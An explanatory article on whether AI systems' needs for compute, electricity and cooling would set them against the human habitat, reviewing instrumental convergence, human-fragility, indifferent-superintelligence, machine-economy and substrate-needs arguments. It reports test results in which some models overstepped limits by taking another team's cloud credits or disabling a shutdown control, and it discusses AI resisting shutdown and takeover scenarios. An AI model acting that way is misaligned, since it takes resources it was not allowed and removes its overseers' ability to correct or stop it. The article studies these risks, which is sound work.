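# Whether AI systems' physical needs would set them together against the human habitat

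## What do AI systems need, and what do humans need?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems need computer chips, a steady supply of electricity and a way to get rid of heat. People need food, drinking water, air with enough oxygen and temperatures their bodies can bear. Some writers on AI safety infer from this difference that advanced AI systems would share an interest in remaking the Earth in ways people could not survive. Others reply that AI systems get what they need through human infrastructure, that they could get it without hurting anyone, or that needing the same things would make them rivals of one another.

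The inference depends on two claims, that AI systems' needs conflict with human needs and that this conflict would put AI systems together on one side. Either could be false on its own. Both claims depend on what the needs are and on whether a machine that needs something has any reason to pursue it, which is not obvious.

### What a running model requires

Most of today's prominent AI systems are large language models, programs that produce text and computer code one small piece at a time. A trained model is a very long list of numbers, called weights. To run, it needs chips that hold the weights in fast memory and do billions of multiplications for every word. This capacity to calculate is called compute. The largest models do not fit on one chip, so they run on many chips connected by fast network links inside a data centre, a building full of computers with its own power supply and cooling.

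In *Energy demand from AI*, the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that compiles energy statistics, lists the parts of a data centre: servers, storage, networking equipment, cooling, a battery system for short power cuts, a backup generator and a connection to the grid. Much of this equipment keeps the power from stopping. AI makes that harder because its power demand is unsteady. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* (2026) reports that demand in an AI data centre repeatedly swings by more than half of rated capacity within a second, and that operators are installing batteries to absorb the swings. The servers also need cooling, since nearly all the electricity that enters a chip leaves it as heat. By 2027 a single rack of servers, about the size of a large refrigerator, could draw as much power at its peak as 65 households.

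Parts also wear out or fall behind newer ones. To replace them, a data centre depends on mines, chip factories and repair staff. The United Nations University's institute for water and the environment (UNU-INWEH, 2026) expects AI infrastructure to generate up to 2.5 million tonnes of electronic waste a year by 2030. The fast memory that AI chips use is already in short supply, and the IEA expects the shortage to last at least until the end of 2027.

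When a data centre loses power, the models in it stop, but their weights remain on disk and can be run again later or in another building. AI systems can therefore recover from losing the things listed above, whereas a person who goes without oxygen for long enough dies.

### How much data centres use

Data centres of all kinds used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billion kilowatt-hours) of electricity in 2025, by the IEA's count, 17 per cent more than the year before. The IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026) puts world consumption in 2025 at 28,600 TWh, so data centres used about 1.7 per cent of the total. (An IEA overview page gives 1.5 per cent for 2025, the same share the agency gives for 2024.) The agency projects that data centres will use about 950 TWh in 2030, or some 3 per cent of world demand.

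AI accounts for a minority of this electricity use, and nobody measures its share directly. The IEA found that consumption by AI-focused data centres rose 50 per cent in 2025 and expects it to triple by 2030. *Environmental Cost of AI's Energy Use* (Aczel, Chamanara and colleagues, 2026), the UNU-INWEH report behind the waste figure above, starts from a slightly lower total. According to Zawya's news summary of the report, *AI to double data centre power and water consumption by 2030*, data centres used 448 TWh in 2025, about a fifth of it for AI, and are projected to use 945 TWh in 2030, 40 per cent of it for AI. AI's consumption would therefore rise from roughly 90 TWh to 380 TWh in five years.

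Estimates of water use differ far more, mainly because of what each one counts:

- Rystad Energy, a consultancy whose work Down To Earth's *Data centre water consumption could triple to 644 billion litres by 2030* describes, puts direct cooling water at 222 billion litres in 2025.
- The IEA's estimate, which the engineering firm Arup quotes, is 560 billion litres a year, rising to 1,200 billion by 2030.
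- Aczel and colleagues arrive at 4.5 trillion litres for 2025 and 9.3 trillion for 2030. They count the water footprint of the electricity.

Rystad's figures imply that data centres use about half a litre of water per kilowatt-hour of electricity, while those of Aczel and colleagues imply ten litres. Most of that gap is probably water used by power stations. The World Bank notes that indirect use can make up 80 per cent or more of a data centre's water.

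Operators can also partly choose how much water they use for cooling. Down To Earth reports that dry cooling, which blows air over sealed coils, saves around 2.15 litres of water for each kilowatt-hour that the computers use, but requires an extra 0.30 to 0.74 kilowatt-hours of electricity. An operator short of water can therefore use more electricity instead, whereas people have no substitute for drinking water.

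Using 485 TWh a year means drawing about 55 gigawatts on average. A human body runs on roughly 100 watts of food energy, so eight billion people run on about 800 gigawatts. If each person drinks two to three litres a day, together they drink between 6 and 9 trillion litres a year, which is not far above the highest estimate for data centres. But drinking is a tiny part of human water use. Farms, industry and households together withdraw roughly 4,000 trillion litres a year, most of it for crops.

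### The two lists side by side

ASHRAE, the American Society of Heating, Refrigerating and Air-Conditioning Engineers, publishes the standard reference for the conditions servers tolerate. It sorts equipment into classes and gives each class two ranges. ASHRAE (2015) defines the allowable range as the one manufacturers design the equipment to function in, and the recommended range as guidance for high reliability and low power use. Most data centre hardware belongs to classes A1 and A2, according to TechTarget's *Data center temperature and humidity guidelines*. The trade magazine Electronics Cooling gives the highest allowable air temperature as 32 °C for A1 and 35 °C for A2. The recommended range is 18 to 27 °C, which would suit most offices. All these temperatures are for the air entering the server, not the air outdoors.

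Heat is dangerous to people when combined with humidity. Physiologists track the combination with the wet-bulb temperature, the reading of a thermometer wrapped in wet cloth, which is the lowest temperature that evaporation can produce. Steven Sherwood and Matthew Huber argued in 2010 that nobody could survive a wet-bulb temperature of 35 °C for more than a few hours, because sweat would no longer carry heat away. In later trials at Pennsylvania State University, the core temperature of young, healthy volunteers began to climb uncontrollably at a wet-bulb temperature of about 31 °C in humid air. The wet-bulb temperature also limits how much data centres can cool by evaporating water.

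| Requirement | Servers | People | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air temperature | 15–32 °C (A1) or 10–35 °C (A2) at the intake | Live comfortably in most of this range; clothing and shelter extend it | Large |
| Humidity | About 8–80% relative humidity, without condensation | Wide range when cool; deadly in heat, at wet-bulb temperatures of about 31–35 °C | Both fail in very humid heat |
| Dust and corrosive gases | Filtered air; corrosion shortens the life of circuits | Tolerate more dust for a time; long exposure damages lungs | Both do better in clean air |
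| Oxygen | None for the chips; power stations that burn fuel use it | Normally 21% of air; unconsciousness below about 10% | None for the chips |
| Fresh water | Useful for cooling, and for many power stations and chip factories | 2–3 litres a day to drink, far more to grow food | Same sources, different necessity |
| Energy | Continuous electricity | 2,000–2,500 kilocalories of food a day | None in form |
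| Interruption | Stops, and can restart | Death within minutes without oxygen, days without water, weeks without food | None |

Servers are more sensitive to temperature than people are. A person with shade and plenty of water can get through a dry afternoon at 45 °C, which is outside the allowable range for A1 and A2 equipment. But people need oxygen and food, and servers need neither. Operators have run servers in sealed capsules of nitrogen on the sea floor. Food is the more important difference because it comes from the biosphere, meaning all living things on Earth and the air, water and land they occupy, and people cannot produce it without soils, crops and a fairly steady climate. The human habitat is the range of temperature, air, water and food supply within which people can live. The human fragility argument starts from the fact that this range is narrower than the machines' with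 respect to oxygen and food.

### Needs, wants and interests

The table does not imply that a server cares whether it gets filtered air. People debating this question tend to confuse three ideas here.

A conditional need is something a system must have in order to run or to reach a goal, whether or not it wants to run. A car needs oil in this sense, because its engine seizes without it. A want is a state of the system that pushes its behaviour toward some outcome, so that it would change course if the outcome became harder to reach. A car has no such state, and will run without oil until the engine fails if the driver lets it. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) gives the remark that a car "didn't want to start this morning" as an example of reading human motives into machines. An outcome is in a system's interest if it makes that system better off by the standard of its own goals.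 Someone who has never heard of a vaccine can have an interest in it without wanting it. A thing with no goals, such as a car, has no interests in this sense, and people who talk about what is good for the car mean what is good for its owner.

Needing electricity and cooling does not by itself give AI systems an interest in having more of them, let alone a shared interest, meaning an outcome that makes each member of a group better off by its own goals. Whether AI systems have either kind of interest depends on their goals.

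### From a need to a pursuit

The thesis of instrumental convergence, the best-known attempt to fill this gap, holds that agents with very different final goals would seek the same means, such as energy and continued operation. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro described a set of "drives" that he expected in sufficiently advanced AI of any design, and defined them as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". His usual example is a robot whose only goal is to win chess games. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) explains how the robot's needs become subgoals. It needs compute to run its chess program, and more compute would win more games, so a robot that plans ahead will try to get more. It can't win games if someone unplugs it, so it will also try to stay plugged in. In his *AGI-08 Talk*, a 2008 lecture whose transcript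 he posted in 2009, Omohundro lists the basic resources as space, time, free energy and matter, which roughly describes, in physical terms, what a data centre consumes.

A simple inequality (not Omohundro's own) shows where the work happens. Let *n* be the number of games the robot expects to win if it stays on, and *q* the chance that resisting shutdown succeeds. Let *h* be the harm that resisting does to people, and *w* the weight that the robot's goals give to such harm. If complying means no more games, the robot resists whenever

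*q* × *n* > *w* × *h*.

Omohundro's robot has *w* = 0, because its goals mention only chess. It would therefore resist being unplugged if it had any chance of success, no matter how much harm that caused. If *w* were large, the robot would let the roboticist unplug it, even though it would need electricity just as much.

Bostrom, a philosopher, gave the thesis its usual form. He argued that certain means make success more likely across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. People file tax returns because doing so serves most of their other aims, not because they feel an urge to. His version also makes the thesis's assumptions clearer. The system must reason from ends to means, and its goal must extend into the future, or it has no reason to survive. A program that can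 copy itself need not protect any particular machine. Gathering resources must also be worth the effort, which it may not be for a system that lacks the technology to use them or faces competitors of similar power.

A modest goal doesn't necessarily limit how many resources a system uses. Bostrom imagines a system that has to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep using resources to recheck the count, as long as checking didn't set back any of its goals.

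### Does the thesis hold for present models?

The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, accepts that power and resources would help with many goals but denies that this settles what agents will do. Money would help him with most of his aims, yet he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he cares about other people and the rule of law. The thesis supports a forecast of catastrophe only if agents would pursue power to a degree that permanently disempowers humanity. That requires a particular kind of misalignment (a difference between an AI's goals and those its makers or users intended), since a system that slightly overvalues green tea is misaligned but harmless. A system is dangerous if it gives human disempowerment far too little weight (a small *w* above) or values its goal so highly that the gain outweighs everything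 else (a huge *n*).

Thorstad's objection shifts the burden of proof more than it reduces the risk. It leaves open how much weight real systems give to the people in their way, and his evidence on that is thin. He told GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine being a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer quickly, then asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research. The model refused and gave sensible reasons, but an answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of what a model does when it has real tools to use.

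*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested how ten models behaved when given seven office-style computing jobs, each with an official procedure and a shortcut, such as taking another team's cloud credits or disabling a shutdown control. Each model did each job three times under each of eight conditions, for a total of 1,680 runs. The models took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1 per cent. Two of Google's Gemini models accounted for two thirds of these cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took the shortcut.

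The differences between conditions are more informative than the average. When the researchers blocked the official route, shortcuts rose from 4 runs in 210 to 37 in 210. Telling the models that success was critical made no difference. Where the rules permitted the shortcut, making it useless for the job cut its use by 7.6 percentage points, roughly as expected if usefulness was part of the cause. In one blocked task, GLM-5.1 moved 500 credits from another team's budget to keep a service running, while GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the job unfinished. Knowing the rule often didn't stop a model. In 69 of the 83 cases that the researchers' audit confirmed as shortcuts taken for the job, the model had opened a document setting out the relevant limits before acting.

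The researchers do not take this as confirmation of the thesis, and found no direct evidence of coherent planning against users. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies of models available up to mid-2025. They rated the evidence for self-preservation "weakly plausible", a grade for the quality and direction of the evidence rather than a probability. None of the studies gave strong grounds for expecting the same behaviour in ordinary use.

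Four of the seven tasks that Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues set concern compute or continued operation: cloud credits, time on AI chips, a training run facing termination and a machine due for decommissioning. In all four, however, the model was trying to finish a job that a user had given it. The tests show that some models overstep limits to secure compute for a task, but not that they have a lasting interest in having more of it.

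## How would different needs lead to conflict?

Even if future AI systems had a lasting interest in more compute, people would be harmed only if the systems damaged something people cannot live without and nobody stopped them. Writers on AI risk have described three ways this could happen. One starts from the narrow range of conditions in which humans can live, another from AI systems that give people no weight, and another from competition between automated companies. People often conflate these accounts, although they rest on different assumptions about what AI systems would be like.

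### A narrow habitat

In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), AI researchers Andrew Critch and David Krueger set out what they call the human fragility argument. They wanted it to hold whatever form AI took, so they did not assume that AI systems would outthink people at everything, or that they would reason from ends to means as instrumental convergence requires.

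Instead they introduced the term *prepotent*. An AI system is prepotent if deploying it would transform the human habitat at least as much as humanity has so far, including through farming and the industrial revolution, and if no group of people could stop or reverse the change, even if everyone in the group agreed to try. People might still be able to steer a prepotent system, because redirecting the change does not count as stopping it.

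Critch and Krueger think a system could become prepotent through a single strong ability, such as doing better science and engineering than all the world's experts together, or persuading governments to hand over their resources. The ability to copy itself quickly might also be enough, just as a virus can kill a far more intelligent animal by turning the animal's cells into more virus.

In their terms, the argument runs:

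1. People can survive only under specific physical conditions, including enough oxygen, liquid water, digestible food, tolerable temperature, pressure and radiation, and few poisons.
2. Machines can work in a much wider range of places, such as under the ocean, in space and on Mars.
3. Most possible future states of the Earth would therefore be unsurvivable for people.
4. A prepotent AI system would change the whole Earth, and people could not stop it.
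5. So deploying such a system, without any effort to make it safe for people, would probably lead to an unsurvivable state.

The conclusion would follow without the claim about machines. That claim matters because machines with our physical limits would have their own reasons to keep the Earth within those limits, whereas machines that can run on Mars could keep running when harvests fail.

Critch and Krueger accept that any particular path to extinction is unlikely and base their argument on the number of paths. If 20 vital conditions each had an independent 5 per cent chance of failing, the chance that at least one would fail would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. But the chances are probably not independent, because a government that monitors the air is likely to monitor the water too. If the same safeguards protected all 20 conditions, so that they held or failed together, the total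 risk could be as low as 5 per cent.

They also compare an "arbitrarily generated" prepotent system to an arbitrarily generated planet, which would almost certainly kill anyone who landed on it. The comparison is too pessimistic as it stands, because industry doesn't draw the Earth's future conditions at random. It starts from a planet where people live now and shifts each condition by some amount a year. Let *m* be the margin between a condition's present value and the limit of what people can survive, and *r* the speed at which industry uses that margin up. People then lose their habitat after *T* years, where

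*T* = the smallest value of *m* / *r* among all the vital conditions.

A random planet usually has no margin for human survival, but Earth has very large margins for some of the conditions people need. Measurements by the Scripps Institution of Oceanography show that the air loses about 19 of every million oxygen molecules a year, mainly because people burn fossil fuels. At that rate, oxygen would take about 26,000 years to fall by half, to roughly the level at which people lose consciousness. If the industries that consume oxygen grew by 10 per cent a year, it would take about 80 years. Fossil fuels could not do this alone, since burning all the known reserves would use up only a few per cent of the oxygen. The margins for temperature and food supply are much thinner.

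Starting from the present Earth gives people time, but sustained growth can use up that time surprisingly fast. Critch and Krueger say that the dangerous changes are those that compound over time, so their argument still holds without the planet comparison, though it becomes an argument about how long growth continues and who limits it.

The word "arbitrarily" is also doubtful, because engineers, companies and governments choose which AI systems to build, and some of them would notice if crops were dying. Critch and Krueger make this point themselves. They say the danger depends on the distribution from which a prepotent system would come, which in turn depends on how much effort people put into safety. They cite research on both sides of whether that effort would be enough. According to Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", complex, tightly coupled systems will fail sooner or later,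 while studies of highly reliable organisations describe hazardous operations that ran for decades without incident. Critch and Krueger offer no estimate, and ask why anyone would take the risk when they could instead build useful AI that isn't prepotent.

They count a prepotent system as misaligned exactly when people could not survive its deployment, so it is true by definition that misaligned prepotent AI would kill everyone. The open question is how likely a prepotent system is to be misaligned in this sense.

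### A superintelligence that gives people no weight

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, authors of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), make stronger assumptions and reach a much more confident conclusion. Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Soares is its president. Their subject is superintelligence, by which they mean AI that is better than every human at every mental task. MIRI's *The Problem* (2025) gives the institute's case, which comes down to six steps:

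1. A superintelligence would pursue goals persistently, because solving long and difficult problems takes persistence.
2. Developers do not know how to give it goals that include a lasting concern for people, so it would probably be indifferent to them.
3. More resources and more control would help it with almost any goal.
4. The air, sunlight, water and food that people depend on, and people's own bodies, consist of matter and energy that it could use for something else.
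5. People would be unable to stop it.
6. It would therefore put the Earth to uses that people could not survive.

MIRI's leaders put the chance of human extinction above 90 per cent if governments do not intervene. Soares said on the podcast Clearer Thinking in 2025 that if a powerful AI doesn't care about people and uses the world's resources for its own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect". In a November 2025 interview on The Great Simplification, a podcast about energy and ecology, he compared the victims to ants that die when builders put up a skyscraper. He added that most goals are easier to achieve in a transformed world, which would give an AI a motive to transform ours. He also made the fragility argument, that humans would not survive most transformations of the world because their habitable zone is so narrow.

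The evidence for indifference comes mostly from evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left many descendants, yet their descendants invented contraception and junk food. Soares infers that training a mind to hit a target gives it drives that match the target during training but can later lead it away from the target. He sees early signs of this in chatbots that encouraged teenagers to kill themselves, even though developers had trained the chatbots to be helpful.

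Soares grants that love for an adopted child is, in evolutionary terms, a misfire of the same kind. The analogy is therefore weaker evidence that AI would be completely indifferent than that it would be unpredictable. Selection for reproduction produced humans, who pay to protect wetlands and still keep horses though they no longer need them for transport. Something similar could happen with AI, but the analogy gives no reason to count on it.

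Soares also argues by counting outcomes. He describes a man who thinks his lottery ticket has a 50 per cent chance of winning because it will either win or lose. Soares says that futures with healthy, free people in them are likewise a tiny target in a vast space of possible futures. As with the random planet, this argument depends on how the outcomes come about. Developers train an AI on human writing and reject versions that behave badly, so its goals are not picked at random. MIRI replies that such training mostly shapes outward behaviour, and that a clever system could behave well until it had a chance to take over. The probability depends more on whether MIRI is right about this than on the size of the target.

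MIRI describes three ways a superintelligence might cause human extinction, two of which involve physical needs. It might take resources that people live on, or it might build so fast that waste and heat ruined the Earth, possibly within months. It might also kill people to stop them from building a second superintelligence with different goals, and it would have that motive even if machines and people had no needs in common.

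An AI that burned everything alive on land as fuel would gain about as much energy as the sun delivers there in a week, and it could do this only once. In an earlier post, *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares recalled that burning a square metre of the biosphere yields about ten times as much energy as collecting a day's sunlight there, though he warned that he hadn't checked the figure for years. It holds up fairly well. Life on land contains about 470 billion tonnes of carbon, or some 3 kilograms per square metre, which would release roughly 110 megajoules if burned. The same area receives about 16 megajoules of sunlight a day, so the ratio is about seven.

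Soares answers that an indifferent system could take both the sun and the biosphere, and would do so as long as harvesting the biosphere yielded more energy than it used. Like the chess robot, the system would give no weight to harm to people (*w* = 0), so any net gain would be enough reason to harvest it.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied under the post that this argument depends on *w* being exactly zero. He guessed that killing people would increase an AI's total resources by between one part in a billion and one part in a trillion, and that keeping the Earth livable would slow its expansion, probably by closer to a month than a year. With so little to gain from killing people, an AI with even a slight preference for human survival would spare them. A trillionth of humanity's income is only about 100 dollars a year, and people spend far more than that on the environment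 and on respecting gods that most of the spenders don't believe in. Christiano still thought an AI takeover had about an even chance of killing billions of people, but he didn't think indifference was the most likely reason.

Yudkowsky and Soares do not expect even this much concern. A central point of *Resources for Chapter 5*, on their book's website, is that AI is unlikely to care about people even a small amount. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky rejects the hope that superintelligences would leave us alone because sparing us would take so few resources. But in his exchange with Christiano, Soares called it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something rather like humans, though he expected such an AI to replace people with something that suited its tastes better. The dispute has moved from whether AI systems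 would need what people need to what they would value, and there is very little evidence about the values of systems nobody has built.

Christiano thought the most likely cause of mass death after a takeover was conflict between powerful AI systems. A month's delay hardly matters to a system with no rivals. But if two rival systems are each doubling their industry every month, and one spends an extra month keeping the air breathable, its industry ends up half the size of the other's and it could lose the war. So even a system that cared somewhat about people might sacrifice them. Yudkowsky and Soares attribute the danger to indifference rather than competition.

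### An economy without people

Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) centres on competition. "Multipolar" means that power lies with many AI systems or organisations, so no single one of them causes the disaster. Critch tells a story in which software learns to do managers' work. Companies that adopt it decide and negotiate faster, so the others fall behind. The automated companies increasingly deal with one another, in materials, real estate, construction, utilities and robotic manufacturing, until they can operate without input from anyone else. Critch calls this network the *production web*.

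For a while people live well on cheap goods, and for that reason no court can find that the companies have harmed anyone. Company boards can no longer tell whether the machines serve humanity or merely keep it content. By the time people are sure that the companies' aims don't include their survival, the factories are too well defended, and too closely bound up with people's basic needs, for anyone to shut them down. Arable land, drinking water and oxygen run low, and eventually people die out. (Given the margins above, land and water would almost certainly run short long before oxygen.)

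Critch tells the story in three versions. In one, software replaces managers first, in another it replaces engineers first, and in the third, banks automate too and regulators demand detailed reports. All three end the same way because competition rewards whoever automates further. He compares this to a group walking to a restaurant. Different people take the lead, and anyone who wanders off hurries to catch up, so the group arrives no matter who is leading. If he is right, repairing or switching off one company's AI would achieve little, because another company would take its place.

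In 2024 he gave the process a name, industrial dehumanization, and put more weight on human choices. He divided the economy in two. The machine economy consists of the industries needed to build, power and maintain machines, such as mining, construction, utilities, manufacturing and freight. The human economy consists of industries that serve people and not machines, such as farming, health care, education and entertainment. Taken together, his accounts give this argument:

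1. Competition favours companies that let AI systems decide and act without waiting for people.
2. Such companies can eventually supply everything that machines need, so they no longer depend on people as workers or customers.
3. The machine economy then outgrows the human economy, and the industries that look after people lose the money and political influence to protect them.
4. Enough people accept this, or profit from it, that nobody stops it.
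5. Pollution, the exhaustion of resources or war makes the Earth unsurvivable for people.

Critch expected between 1 and 10 per cent of humanity to go along with the process, gaining power from it until they too died. Some would put their own or their group's aims first. Others would welcome the end of humanity or see AI as its rightful heir. He based this partly on conversations with hundreds of colleagues, which led him to judge that more than 1 per cent of AI developers, and perhaps as many as 10 per cent, would accept human extinction for the sake of other goals. This is an impression rather than a survey result, and the people he talked to may not be typical.

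He also estimated a chance of about 35 per cent that humanity would die out because it lost control of one of the first systems with artificial general intelligence (AI able to do any intellectual work that people can). He gave a 50 per cent chance that people would survive that stage and then die out through industrial dehumanization, which left 15 per cent for survival. His figures imply that even if humanity came safely through the arrival of the first such systems, it would have a 77 per cent chance (50 out of 65) of dying out later. He thought people would most likely cede control between 2030 and 2040, and that the last of them would die between 2040 and 2050. These forecasts are one researcher's judgement in 2024, and he asked readers to treat them as something they could help to change. He had started a health care company partly to strengthen an industry that serves people, so he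 was acting on the forecast and had a business interest in one of the remedies.

The machine economy would endanger people if its industries took the land and water that farms use. Outgrowing the human economy would not be alarming in itself, since farming has shrunk to about 4 per cent of the world economy while harvests have reached record levels. Data centres so far use far less water than farms. Solar developers in the United States often pay landowners several times the rent that a crop farmer would, but solar power occupies far less than 1 per cent of farmland because demand for electricity is limited and local authorities restrict where panels can go. In Critch's future, neither limit would hold, because machines would always have uses for more power and governments that restricted them would fall behind those that didn't.

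Christiano made a different objection, that competition determines how much companies produce but not how the proceeds are used. Companies already compete hard, and their owners spend the profits on houses and doctors. If AI systems did what a company's owners wanted, hungry owners would tell them to grow food. Critch answered that owners would gradually lose control. A company whose board meets often with its automated chief executive to correct its decisions is slower than one whose board doesn't. Every board might prefer that all of them kept up the meetings, but a board that did so alone would put its company at a disadvantage.

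This answer explains how owners could lose touch with their companies, but not fully why they would starve. Critch's original story helps explain this by also assuming that the companies' real objectives are large, opaque networks of numbers, which training adjusted for productive business practices. The machines of the production web therefore already aim at something other than what their owners want, and competition makes the difference worse. Without that assumption, Critch's argument requires owners who value their competitive position above their own lives, or who notice the danger too late. Most people with money or political power don't want to die, and a process that takes ten or twenty years gives them time to notice. Critch's forecast of extinction depends on their failing to agree on a response.

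### What would AI systems have to be like?

None of the three arguments depends on AI systems hating people. The superintelligence MIRI describes might kill people deliberately, but only as a precaution or to get at resources. The arguments' other assumptions differ widely.

| | Human fragility | Indifferent superintelligence | Machine economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goals of the AI systems | None in particular | Lasting goals that give people no weight | More production in each company's own industry |
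| Competition | Not needed | Not needed | Essential |
| Consent of some people | Not needed | Not needed | Essential |
| Number of AI systems | One or many | One is enough | Many |
| Why people cannot stop it | True by definition of "prepotent" | AI outmatches them | They give up control little by little |
| What kills people | Any vital condition leaving the survivable range | Loss of resources, heat and waste, or deliberate killing | Pollution, exhausted resources or war |

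Arguments with weaker assumptions can predict less. Critch and Krueger assume almost nothing about what AI systems want, and conclude only that an unstoppable system would be dangerous if nobody took care. Yudkowsky and Soares can explain why people would die, but their explanation depends on a claim about the goals of minds that do not exist yet. Critch's economic argument starts from pressures that anyone can observe in business today, but it depends on many further steps, and people could interrupt any of them.

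All three leave open whether AI systems would act together. Critch and Krueger expect many powerful systems, because the makers of a successful one would sell copies and their competitors would imitate it. But they define an "AI system" as any collection of automated decision-making units, and say the units need not be cooperating or competing. If a thousand machines that ignored one another made the air unbreathable, they would count as one prepotent system. Causing the damage together would not give the machines a shared interest in it, just as drivers cause a traffic jam together without any of them wanting it.

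The argument from indifference applies even if there is only one AI. Soares said in his exchange with Christiano that he doubts there would be long fights over resources, because he thinks a single system could gain a decisive lead. If there were several systems, energy captured by one would be unavailable to the others. MIRI expects an AI to get rid of people because they might build another AI with different goals, which also implies that AI systems with different goals threaten each other. Yudkowsky has argued elsewhere that superintelligences would cooperate among themselves and leave people out. His argument is based on their ability to understand each other's workings well enough to make reliable agreements, rather than on their need for electricity.

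Critch's argument fits least well with the idea that AI systems would all be on one side. The companies in the production web trade with one another but keep racing because nobody has arranged for all of them to slow down. He has described the result as a failure of bargaining, and thinks the remedy is an agreement that holds everyone back at once. Automated companies that were good at making agreements could end the race and spare the farmland, or they could divide the farmland among themselves, and their need for power and cooling would be the same either way.

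## Could selection among machines ruin the habitat without any AI wanting it?

The automated companies in Critch's story have objectives, but Forrest Landry, a systems theorist and philosopher of design, argues that machines could make the Earth unlivable for people even if no machine had this as a goal or as a step in a plan. He thinks this would happen even if the first such machines cared about human survival. Remmelt Ellen, who learned the argument from Landry and has defended it in long online discussions, calls it substrate-needs convergence. A substrate is the physical material a system runs on.

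The thesis applies only to machines that can keep themselves going without people. *Substrate Needs Convergence*, a short introduction to it, describes them as a fully self-sufficient machine ecosystem. Today's data centres depend on human miners, chip makers and repair staff, so they don't qualify. According to the thesis, nobody could ever build such an ecosystem in a form compatible with biological life, so the only safe course is not to build one.

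### From worn-out parts to a changed planet

The argument begins with the fact that machines break down. A machine population that lasts without people therefore has to make its own spare parts, which means running mines, chemical plants and chip factories. This work affects the surroundings in more ways than the machines can track. The machines also keep changing as they learn, rewrite their code and install new hardware that differs slightly from the old. Some changes happen to help the changed parts last longer or multiply, so those parts become more common, whether or not any system intended it.

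Suppose ten thousand automated mines run slightly different control software, and one version has drifted into skipping a stage of wastewater treatment. The saving lets mines with that version expand a little faster than the others. After enough rounds of expansion, most mines use it and the rivers are poisonous. This can happen without any system planning it or detecting that people downstream are dying.

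Landry and Ellen also claim that the conditions that help hardware last and multiply lie mostly outside the range in which people can live, so the effects that selection retains would gradually push the environment out of that range. Landry estimates that this would take less than 500 years. Ellen expects it to happen this fast because machines could reuse functions already in human-made software, copy code almost instantly, and reproduce hardware in days or months.

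Instrumental convergence depends on planning, as with Omohundro's chess robot, but Landry's account doesn't require any machine to plan. Ellen compares the process to the evolution of feathers. Small dinosaurs had no incentive or plan to turn the hair-like growths on their front legs into feathers. Similarly, the hardware has a conditional need but no wants or interests. Landry therefore thinks that good goals would not be enough, because selection could change a system's goals or act on effects that the system had overlooked.

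Landry and Ellen also claim that no system, however intelligent, can hold off selection forever, because a system can model and correct only some of its effects on the world, while selection acts on all of them. *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, which summarizes the thesis in nine steps and was checked by Ellen, omits the proof of this claim, and a reader who requested it was asked to be patient.

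### What microbes did to the air

Living things have changed the whole atmosphere before, without intending to. Until about 2.4 billion years ago, the air held almost no oxygen. Cyanobacteria, a group of microbes, had evolved a kind of photosynthesis that uses water and releases oxygen as waste. Because water was so common, they could spread nearly everywhere. For a long time, volcanic gases and iron dissolved in the sea absorbed the oxygen. Once oxygen was released faster than these could absorb it, it built up in the air, which geologists call the Great Oxidation Event. Oxygen damages cells that have no defences against it, so many microbes probably died out or retreated into mud and deep water. Biologists infer these deaths from chemistry, because microbes leave few fossils.

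The Great Oxidation Event shows that selection among mindless organisms can transform a planet in ways that harm others. It gives much less support to the claim that the environment drifts towards what the successful organisms need. Cyanobacteria spread because they had a better source of energy. The oxygen they released did not help them at first, and they had to evolve defences against it themselves. The comparison with machines also fails because the change took many millions of years and because microbes could not measure the oxygen and decide to release less.

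In a similar case, people damaged their habitat without intending to, then acted to limit the harm. In the twentieth century, chemical companies sold chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) as coolants because they were stable and safe to handle, but CFCs also damaged the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. Chemists warned of the danger in 1974, scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica in 1985, and governments agreed to cut production in 1987.

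*What if Alignment is Not Enough?* answers cases like this by arguing that people restrain themselves because they depend on the environment they are damaging, whereas machines on a different substrate would have no such built-in reason. That is true of machines that don't care about people, but Landry's argument is also meant to cover machines that do, and they would have a reason to act.

### Would the machines evolve at all?

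Natural selection requires variation that offspring inherit. It also has to outpace whatever is working against it. Suppose that in each generation a variant multiplies faster than its competitors by a fraction *s*, and that human or machine operators find and remove a fraction *d* of its copies. The variant becomes more common only if

(1 + *s*) × (1 − *d*) > 1.

If *s* is 3 per cent and nobody removes anything, a variant that begins as one machine in a million will make up half the population after about 470 generations. With one generation a year, that would roughly match Landry's estimate, though he did not derive it this way. But operators could stop the variant from spreading by removing just 3 per cent of its copies in each generation, which would cancel its advantage.

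Ellen replies that correction is itself a form of selection. Operators remove the variants they can detect, which leaves the undetectable ones (*d* = 0) to multiply. This is a serious problem for inspecting software, but less so for monitoring the habitat, because a change in code is harder to notice than a change in the air everyone breathes. Ellen grants that machines could measure and control temperature and pressure, but thinks hardware would also favour countless subtler conditions that nobody was tracking. Even so, to kill everyone, at least one of those conditions would have to become deadly across the whole planet without anyone tracing the cause in time.

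Critics also doubt that there would be much variation to select from. Computers can copy files exactly and check the copies. A standard 256-bit checksum, a short code calculated from a file's contents, would miss a random copying error about once in 10⁷⁷ cases. Boudry and Friederich point out in *The Selfish Machine?* that most computer viruses reproduce without mutating, which makes them at best a marginal case of natural selection.

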